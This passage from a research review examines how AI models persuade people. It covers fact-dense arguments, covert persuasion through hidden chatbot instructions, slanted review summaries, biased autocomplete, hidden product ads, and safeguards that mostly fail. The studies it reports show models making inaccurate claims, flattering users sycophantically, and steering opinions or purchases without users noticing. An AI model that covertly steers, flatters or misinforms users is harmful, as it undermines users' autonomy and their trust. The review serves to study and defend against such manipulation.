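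Another part of the same project suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's opinion most, and sent that one. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or roughly a seventh of the gain. The selected replies must also have been more persuasive for some other reason. They may have contained better arguments or put the same arguments more attractively, but the published figures don't separate the two.

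Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that density accounts for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion between all their experimental conditions, and for 75 percent among models that companies had already trained for general use. Those are high figures for a single variable, but other variables may account for the rest.

Newer models seem to supply more claims without being specifically prompted to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, with the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same issues. The newer model is the most obvious explanation for the increase, but nobody compared the models directly.

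### When the facts are wrong

Checkable claims can also be false. The fact-checking software rated 81 percent of all claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, and this share tended to be lower in the most persuasive conditions.

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
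| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

A model asked for more and more facts may run out of accurate ones. The errors would then be a by-product of the strategy rather than the reason it works, and some evidence supports this. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model to use made-up information and found no gain in persuasion. But that instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive false claims can be.

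Either way, information isn't automatically the honest alternative to rhetoric, since an invented statistic can be as manipulative as a misleading story.

### Taking the facts out

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran a more direct test by removing the facts from conversations about conspiracy theories to see how much persuasive effect remained. Participants described a theory they believed and why they believed it. A model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They rated it again after talking to an AI that argued against the theory.

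The first experiment, with 1,290 Americans, compared the original conversation with versions that each changed one feature.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
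| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. Persuasion may not explain all of its 3.8-point reduction in belief, because in a second experiment belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who had chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

This is stronger evidence for the importance of content than the slope is, because the researchers deliberately removed the content. But the model replaced it with many more stories and more discussion of the harm that conspiracy theories do, and still repeated that the theory was false. The experiment therefore compares a reasoned case with a mixture of stories, empathy and flat contradiction, which some participants may have found irritating. It also removed facts and reasoning together, so it can't show which of them people need.

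The other rows are less informative than they look, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the full effect. The short replies halved the number of words in a conversation, from 1,226 to 588, and cut the claims from 26 to 18. If each claim added 0.30 points here too, losing eight or nine of them would reduce the effect by about 2.6 points, which this experiment would probably miss. The result therefore neither contradicts the larger study nor shows that short replies are as persuasive as longer ones.

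Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants to test whether people were simply deferring to an AI they thought of as clever and impartial. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about two extra points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. But the conversations still lowered belief by 10.7 points among those whose trust was one standard deviation below average. Simple deference would presumably have had little effect on these sceptics, though a long list of facts could still have impressed them, whatever they thought of its source.

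### The same arguments, delivered differently

The opposite test is to keep the arguments and change the delivery. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans in all, one on immigration and the other on whether teachers should bring their own politics into the classroom. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to control groups. With the rest, GPT-4 argued against their views by one of four methods:

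- a single generic message
- a single message fitted to the participant's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change position.

The researchers predicted that persuasion would increase in that order. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who think harder about good arguments should change their minds more, and talking about an argument should make people think harder. All four methods moved opinion, by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, but neither fitting the message to the person nor turning it into a conversation clearly helped. The researchers also found that the texts differed in presentation but used similar arguments, which fits the idea that the arguments produced most of the persuasion.

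Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Both findings could be true, because Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of two points or more. If a single message moves people by three points, a conversation that is 50 percent more persuasive moves them by 4.5, and their study could easily miss the extra 1.5 points. A nine-minute conversation also has room for many more claims than a 200-word message, so some of its advantage may come from information rather than from the interaction itself.

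The conspiracy experiments point to a similar compromise, since most of the benefit seems to come from the first good answer. One tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79 percent of the conversation's effect (interval 58 to 101 percent).

### Why the AI beat the debaters

If information matters this much, a model should have a large advantage over people because it can write much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing AI with several groups of human persuaders. One group consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points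 more than they did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2.

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore slowed the AI down and limited its length. This was awkward, because models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day:

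next target = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*),

where *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the data already collected. If they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first half, they would ask for 42 in the second.

With this handicap, the AI did no better than debaters who had by then received extra coaching (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

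The handicap reduced words, speed and claims together, so it doesn't prove that the claims were what mattered, but the statistical evidence favours them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims predicted 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and claims were a better predictor than words. Averages are much easier to predict than individuals, so this doesn't mean that a particular person's reaction is predictable. After adjustment for the number of claims, the AI's remaining advantage over humans was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

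Confident wording did not explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and its advantage was just as large after adjusting for both. Favoring other approaches over facts didn't seem to help the humans either. In 71 percent of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

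### Reasons, or a show of expertise

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages with more claims tend to be more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining any of them. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

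The third possibility complicates the simple contrast between content and style. In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a large number of facts that nobody examines is a peripheral cue, like a white coat or a deep voice, so the content would persuade in the same way that style does.

Some results fit this explanation. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot. Participants evidently weren't checking much. But this doesn't prove that they weren't thinking, because someone who believes a false statistic and reasons sensibly from it will also change their mind.

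The follow-up survey gives some evidence on the other side. According to the model, opinions that rest on surface cues should fade faster. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Both effects had mostly faded, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Its rapid, lengthy messages don't seem to have produced less lasting agreement than slower human ones, though the remaining effects are so small that the comparison is rough.

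None of these studies padded an argument with true but irrelevant claims, which would test the question properly. If the padded version persuaded as well as one with the same number of relevant claims, people would be responding to the number of claims.

Facts may also be less useful for getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier finding that dense information was less effective at producing political action than at changing attitudes. In their fundraising experiment, they gave the AI the narrower task of supplying concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children achieves. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15p more than those who talked to professional fundraisers, but about four and a half months later neither group's conversations had any detectable effect on a new donation.

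### Eight weeks of hints

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to discuss the topic. A company that wanted to influence people who hadn't, such as those using a chatbot to plan a holiday, would have to slip its message into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well that works.

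Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For four weeks, 3,160 registered voters used it to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was to mention the policy in passing when the conversation turned to a topic like jobs or taxes, and it could add a sentence or two of argument at most once per conversation. The other voters used an ordinary version. At the end, 632 voters from this second group had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

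| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in the share supporting $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming the policy | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The first effect in the left-hand column is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero (interval −1.6 to 3.7).

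One problem was that the covert chatbot had few openings to raise basic income, and it did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had never encountered the policy. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent still never encountered it.

Velez and colleagues estimated what the effect would be among people who did receive the argument. The hidden instruction raised the share who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives

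0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings met the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded. A lack of opportunities is therefore only part of the explanation. A remark about basic income in the middle of somebody's question about rent is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation on the subject.

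The tenfold gap probably overstates the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14, or two fifths of the open effect, though these people weren't a random group. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

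The two treatments differed in length, focus and timing as well as openness, so the result also isn't evidence that secrecy makes an argument weaker. In the conspiracy experiment, telling people about the AI's aim made no detectable difference.

Users of the covert version rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If a company made its chatbot push harder, more people would presumably notice. Velez and colleagues chose a policy on which few Americans have firm opinions, so changing people's minds about abortion or a presidential candidate would probably be harder. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train the model to persuade, or keep trying to persuade users for years.

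### Seeming persuasive

Asking people which of two texts is more persuasive is much cheaper than running a field experiment with thousands of people, but the answers can be misleading, as research on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView suggests. People post an opinion there and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a delta (Δ), which gives researchers a record of actual persuasion.

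In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) took 100 posts and, for each, paired a human reply that had earned a delta with a reply by GPT-3.5. Three crowd workers read each pair and chose the reply they thought more likely to change the original poster's view. The majority chose the GPT-3.5 reply in 83 percent of cases.

These readers were guessing what would persuade somebody else. Each human reply was written for a person who then said it had changed their mind, but nobody knows whether any of the AI's replies would have done so. The 83 percent therefore measures how persuasive the texts seemed. It may be a poor guide to how persuasive they were, because in the wider study the models' replies conveyed knowledge less often than the successful human ones, and conveying knowledge was among the features most associated with earning a delta. Nearly all the models' replies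 signalled trust in the poster, often with the phrase in the paper's title. That may have impressed the readers, though they preferred the AI's replies about as often whether or not those replies also conveyed knowledge.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, examined what was associated with real deltas. They matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, all written by people before chatbots were common.

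| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio for success |
|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 |
| Words that weren't in the original post | 1.15 |
| Definitive wording, such as "certainly" | 1.07 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (not quite significant) |

An odds ratio of 1.46 would raise an even chance of success to 59 percent, while 1.07 would raise it to about 52. Confident wording seems to have helped a little, and links and fresh material somewhat more. But the researchers didn't assign any of these features, and people who write long replies with links may also know and care more. Length is also only a rough measure of content. Visitors who invite strangers to change their minds are probably more open to argument than most people.

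Language models were poor judges of persuasion. When Chen and colleagues had eight models play the original poster and decide whether a reply had changed their view, agreement with the real posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Definitive wording made the models no more likely to report a changed view. They favoured replies that stuck closely to the post, while people favoured new material. A campaign that used a model to pick its most persuasive draft could easily pick the wrong one.

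People who take part in a conversation can also misjudge its influence on them. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, recruited 616 British adults, most of whom spent about ten minutes talking aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. The researchers either gave the model no position or told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough. They didn't tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the model.

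| Position given to the model | Shift relative to the control group (11-point scale) | Conversations with new evidence | Conversations that engaged with the user's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
| Too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

When the model argued that feminism had gone too far, it hedged and changed the subject more often and had less effect. Yet participants found it about as persuasive as in the other conditions. The difference could reflect the model's own leanings or a shortage of good arguments for that side.

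Another model judged about nine in ten of the conversations to be sycophantic, meaning that GPT-4o flattered the user's opinion or avoided really challenging it. People in these conversations felt better, thought the model agreed with them more, and rated it as more persuasive, but they didn't change their opinions any more than people in the other conversations did.

This fits the repeated finding that people's ratings of an assistant are a poor guide to its influence. But it is only weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade, because Frantzi and colleagues didn't assign flattery at random. Their estimate is also imprecise because so few conversations were free of flattery. Its margin of error, about half a point in either direction, is larger than the entire shift produced by the model that argued feminism had gone too far.

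## Selection experiments: summaries and suggestions that choose what to stress

People who discuss politics or conspiracy theories with a model can usually tell that it is arguing with them, but an argument is harder to notice in a summary of customer reviews or a writing tool's suggestion for finishing a sentence. A model that writes either of these has to choose among many true things, and its choices can favour one side without any false statements. Experiments have found that such choices can change what people think and, less consistently, how they shop. These effects come from emphasis framing rather than tone, because selection changes what the reader knows.

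### One review, two summaries

Suppose a customer has written this (invented) review of some headphones:

> The sound is excellent, and they're comfortable enough to wear all day. The battery lasts five hours, not the twelve it says on the box. A hinge cracked after two months, but the shop replaced them without any fuss. For £40 I'd buy them again, though not for travelling.

A model could summarise it like this:

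> Excellent sound and all-day comfort. The shop replaced a faulty pair without any fuss, and the customer would buy them again.

Or like this:

> The battery lasts less than half the time stated on the box, and a hinge cracked after two months. It isn't suited to travelling, though the sound is excellent.

| Choice | Favourable summary | Unfavourable summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to leave out | Battery life, the advice about travelling | Comfort, the replacement, the wish to buy them again |
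| What to put first | The sound | The battery |
| How to describe the damage | "A faulty pair" | "A hinge cracked after two months" |

Both summaries are true to the review, although it is odd to stress "all-day comfort" when the headphones run for only five hours. The omissions matter most, because a shopper who reads only the favourable summary doesn't know about the weak battery and so can't allow for it, however carefully they think.

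A tool that completes sentences makes the same kind of choice. After the words "Social media helps people", it could suggest "keep in touch with old friends" or "spread rumours faster than ever". Both are broadly true, but whoever runs the tool can use a hidden instruction to make it favour one kind of suggestion.

### How often summaries change the balance

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.4 percent of cases.

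| Model | Reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |

Gemma and Qwen, the newest of the six models, did worst on the interviews, so the problem isn't limited to the oldest ones. But all six are small or old by current standards, and the best models of 2026 may do better.

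An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down the changes for the first four models in the table. With reviews, these models toned down praise more often than they exaggerated it. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6 to 7 percent of summaries for three of the models and 21 percent for Phi-3. About 4 percent of summaries were positive when the review had been neutral or negative.

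One of the paper's examples shows how rough the labels are. A customer liked a Samsung tablet's apps, speed and light weight but disliked its storage and battery, and was returning it. GPT-3.5's summary kept the complaints and some of the praise, but left out the speed, the weight and the remark that the customer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary is less balanced than the review, but the review could arguably be labelled negative too, since the customer was returning the tablet.

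Some of the labels are also simply wrong. In their replies to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini matched customers' star ratings for 92 percent of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8 percent of the originals and, independently, 8 percent of the summaries, up to about 15 percent of faithful summaries would seem to have changed the framing (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). That is as high as the rates for the two Llama models on reviews. Such errors probably account for less than this, because if the classifier mislabels a review, it is likely to mislabel the summary in the same way.

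One reviewer objected that the study included no summaries written by people, who might change the balance just as often. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they couldn't say whether models were worse than people. They had also picked unusually long reviews, which leave a model more to cut.

A summary can also skew a reader's impression by favouring one part of the source. The researchers split each source into thirds and used embeddings to check which parts the summary resembled. In about 10 percent of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. That could mislead shoppers when a review opens with praise and only later explains what went wrong. But people often put their main point first, so some of this may be good summarising.

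Summaries of many reviews seem to be more positive than the reviews themselves. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where travellers most need accurate information.

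Part of this gap may come from comparing a summary with an average. Suppose nine guests write reviews that score 0.9 and one writes a review that scores −0.9, for an average of 0.72. A summary that reported nine delighted guests and one unhappy one could score about 0.9, because the scoring software mainly weighs positive words against negative ones. The summary would look too cheerful even though it included the unhappy guest. Quan and Shen also didn't test any readers, so we can't tell from their data whether the difference affected bookings.

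### What shoppers do

Alessa and colleagues gave 70 people either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or models' summaries of those reviews. People said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52 percent after reading an original review. Those who read summaries were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* and the paper's abstract both describe summary readers as 32 percent more likely to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is 62 percent.

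These were far from typical summaries. The researchers used only cases in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Among the four older models, this happened in about 4 percent of review summaries. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and all other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be

0.04 × 32 ≈ 1.3 percentage points,

and the more numerous summaries that muted praise would presumably pull the other way.

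The content also differed, since a positive summary of a negative review has to leave out or alter the reasons for not buying. The researchers compared these summaries with full reviews rather than with accurate summaries, so some of the effect may also come from brevity. The experiment is good evidence that people rely on what they read in a summary, but much weaker evidence of how AI summaries affect shopping in general.

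In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues tested selection on real customers. From November 2024 to August 2025, a car-selling website in Asia randomly assigned 152,634 users to see either no summary of a car's reviews or one of six kinds. Three kinds listed both strengths and weaknesses, such as a roomy interior and difficulty parking in cities, and three listed only strengths. The site labelled some summaries as written by AI and some as written by a human editor, and left the rest unlabelled. The researchers recorded how often users who viewed a car requested a dealer appointment and how often they bought the car.

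| Label on the summary | Appointments: balanced | Appointments: strengths only | Purchases: balanced | Purchases: strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51% | 2.70% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Human editor | 2.41% | 2.70% | 0.14% | 0.16% |
| AI | 2.97% | 2.47% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses led to about one extra appointment for every 500 cars viewed, and no reliable increase in purchases. This effect is far smaller than the 32 points in the laboratory. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, and people spending that much have good reason to look beyond a summary.

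The AI label changed the pattern. With it, summaries that listed only strengths led to fewer appointments than those that also listed weaknesses, but more than twice as many purchases, though only 87 against 38. Choi and colleagues suggest that readers expect an AI to have processed a great many reviews, so they take its list of weaknesses more seriously, which makes them want to ask a dealer about the car but less willing to buy it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. All these comparisons varied whether customers were told about weaknesses, so they don't measure the effect of tone.

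A one-sided summary matters more if people read nothing else. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, where AI summaries raised purchase rates and drew users away from detailed reviews and towards looking at more hotels. The experiment tested the effect of having a summary, not the effect of its slant, and seeing more hotels may well have helped people choose. But someone who skips the reviews is unlikely to find out what the summary omitted.

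### A news story with one side missing

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) varied tone and selection separately. They had models rewrite a news article about FEMA, the US disaster agency, in four ways, using either neutral or highly emotional language and giving either one perspective or at least two. Forty-five Americans read each version, and another 45 read the original. All the readers rated the article from 1 to 7.

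| Version | Biased | Trustworthy | Arguments unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral, several perspectives | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one perspective | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Emotional, several perspectives | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Emotional, one perspective | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

No two versions differed reliably. The versions with one perspective averaged 5.40 for imbalance, the same as the versions with several, even though the models had removed or sidelined the opposing views. Readers can't easily tell that an argument is missing if they have never seen it.

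They may also have paid little attention. They gave the original article at least 5 out of 7 for being biased, for being trustworthy and for being unbalanced, which suggests that some of them chose high numbers for everything. Groups of 45 are also too small to reliably detect effects that are less than medium-sized.

Emotional wording had a clearer effect on how people felt. On a five-point scale, disgust rose from 2.62 with the original to as much as 3.36, and anxiety from 2.84 to 3.53. This is closer to an effect of tone, but the emotional versions also tended to keep or expand direct quotations that the neutral ones dropped. Readers rated only the article and their own feelings, so the ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind about FEMA.

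### Suggestions that finish the sentence

Writing tools can influence the writer as well as the reader. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a GPT-3-generation assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. People with an opinionated assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023).

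Participants also answered a survey afterwards, and their answers had shifted towards the assistant's side, though most had not noticed its slant. The posts alone don't show that anyone's opinion changed, because someone in a hurry may accept a sentence they don't believe.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments, involving 2,582 participants in total, in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). The work appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The issues included standardised testing in education, the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's position.

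PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Because such a scale has four steps, this is roughly 12 points out of 100. People moved about as much in nine-minute conversations with a model told to supply plenty of facts, though the issues and questions were different. Participants took the surveys right after writing, so the results don't show how long the change lasts.

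The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This group was self-selected and may differ from the rest, but the result implies that reading a suggestion can be enough to cause the shift. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a likely reason. People writing with an opinionated assistant moved from recalling their own ideas to judging and elaborating the assistant's. If the assistant suggests that standardised tests favour families who can pay for tutors, a writer who rejects the sentence has still thought about tutors, and has perhaps spent less time on their own ideas.

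A slanted assistant both gives people new arguments and changes how they encounter them, so comparing its users with people who write alone can't separate the two effects. A later version of the paper, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2025), comes closest to holding content equal by comparing live suggestions with similar arguments in static text. The live suggestions changed opinions more, so something besides the arguments seems to have mattered, perhaps that they arrived just as the writer was looking for something to say. But people may skim a list of arguments and read every suggestion that appears beside their cursor, so the two groups may still have taken in different amounts of content.

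The shift was no smaller when the researchers told participants about the bias before they wrote, or explained it to them afterwards. This surprised the team, because both methods had worked against misinformation in earlier research. One possible reason is that people can check claims they've been warned are false, but people warned about slanted suggestions still don't know which considerations are missing. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, about three quarters of users called the slanted suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Each suggestion may well have been reasonable on its own, since the imbalance was in the set as a whole.

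The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so the experiments don't show how much an ordinary writing tool influences its users. But ordinary models aren't neutral, and some change the stance of political posts when users only ask them to improve the posts.

### Answers with a sponsor

A company that earns money from recommendations has a motive to influence what its chatbot selects. In 2024, Brian Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers, and tested it with 179 people. Participants had trouble detecting the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones.

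An answer that recommends a particular product differs in content from the plain answer. Preferring an answer is also different from buying the product it mentions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people fail to notice commercial steering than that the steering works.

It might work better than covert political argument, which had little effect partly because everyday conversations seldom gave the chatbot a chance to bring up politics. Someone who asks which frying pan to buy has already raised the subject and probably has no firm opinion to overcome.

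Such steering would also be very hard for a customer to notice. Suppose five frying pans are equally good. An impartial assistant might recommend each pan to about one customer in five. An assistant working for one manufacturer could recommend that company's pan to everyone, with accurate praise for its handle and coating. Each customer would get a sensible answer, and only someone who compared many customers' answers would see the pattern.

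## Tests of safeguards, and the rules on manipulation

Customers can't easily detect this kind of steering, so protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as a warning, a change to the model, or a law. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards. Warnings and labels have mostly made little difference, and the one change to a model that clearly worked also made its writing less popular. European law and developers' own rules cover deliberate deception fairly well, but it is much less clear how they apply to slanted emphasis.

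### Warning the writer

In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, yet approved paragraphs that did so. They may simply not have known that it happens. To find out, the researchers repeated the writing task with 669 new people in late 2025. Three of the four groups saw a pop-up warning before they edited the model's paragraph, and again before they chose between it and their own:

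- One group read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, which earlier writers had welcomed.
- One read that it tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, which earlier writers had disliked.
- One read about all four effects.

Without a warning, writers edited 23.1 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8 percent of them to their own. None of the warnings changed either figure significantly. Each group had only about 160 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but it would have detected a large one.

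Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers accept these paragraphs. But the pop-up described only what AI tends to do, not what it had done to the paragraph each writer was reading. Someone who already holds an opinion may notice nothing wrong with a firmer version of it. A specific warning, such as "readers will probably think you feel more strongly about this than you do", might work better.

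General warnings about slanted writing suggestions also failed to reduce how much the suggestions shifted people's opinions. Half of the people who could check the health assistant Aida's claims by pressing a button never did so.

### Choosing among ten drafts

The researchers then tried to change the models' output. Another 769 writers each received three AI paragraphs: one written as before, one with an extra instruction, and one chosen from several drafts. The models worked only from bullet points, because they had exaggerated opinions most with that input. A group of 2,543 readers rated the paragraphs.

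The 113-word instruction explained the problem to the model and asked it to preserve the writer's position. Ordinary AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did. With the instruction, the gap was 6.2 points. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.08), and even if it was real, most of the gap remained.

The other method, called reranking, uses two scoring models that the team trained on readers' ratings from the main study. It has four steps:

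1. The first scoring model reads the writer's bullet points and predicts where readers of the writer's own paragraph would place the writer on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for).
2. The writing assistant produces ten drafts.
3. The second scoring model predicts where readers would place the author of each draft.
4. The software picks the draft that comes closest to the writer's own level of extremity, meaning the distance from the midpoint of 50.

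Each draft gets a penalty of

*w* × | |draft − 50| − |writer − 50| |,

where *w* is 0.688 if the draft is more extreme than the writer and 0.448 if it is more moderate. These weights are the shares of earlier writers who objected to each kind of change. Suppose the writer's predicted score is 70, which is 20 from the midpoint. A draft that scores 85 is 15 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 10.3. A draft at 74 gets 2.8, and one at 65 gets 2.2. The software picks the draft at 65, although 74 is closer to 70, because writers mind seeming too moderate less.

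The formula ignores which side of the midpoint a draft is on. A draft that scored 30 would get no penalty, since it is also 20 points away from it. This should rarely matter when every draft comes from the same bullet points, but the formula would be a poor safeguard against the reversals that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in political posts.

Reranking worked fairly well even though the predictions were rough, with average errors of about 6 points for the paragraphs and 9 for the bullet points. It cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, a reduction of 54.6 percent. But writers liked the results less, preferring the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8 percent of cases, compared with 58.9 percent without reranking.

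The likely reason is that reranking also removed some of what writers wanted. It reduced the AI's boost to apparent confidence and clarity by 27 percent each, and to apparent knowledge by 17 percent. Readers form all these impressions from the same words. If a model changes "we should probably raise this tax" to "we must raise this tax", the writer sounds surer and the sentence is easier to follow, but the opinion also seems more extreme. In readers' ratings, extremity correlated with confidence at 0.60, with clarity at 0.52, and with knowledge at 0.28. The more closely an impression correlated with extremity, the more reranking tended to weaken the AI's effect on it.

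It may be possible to break the link. The sentence "I am certain that the evidence is mixed" is both confident and moderate, and a model trained to write such sentences might do better than software that can only choose from ten existing drafts. But as Röttger and colleagues point out, developers have little reason to build a less distorting assistant if users like it less.

### Labels on AI-written messages

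Labeling AI-written text is a popular proposal for protecting readers. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

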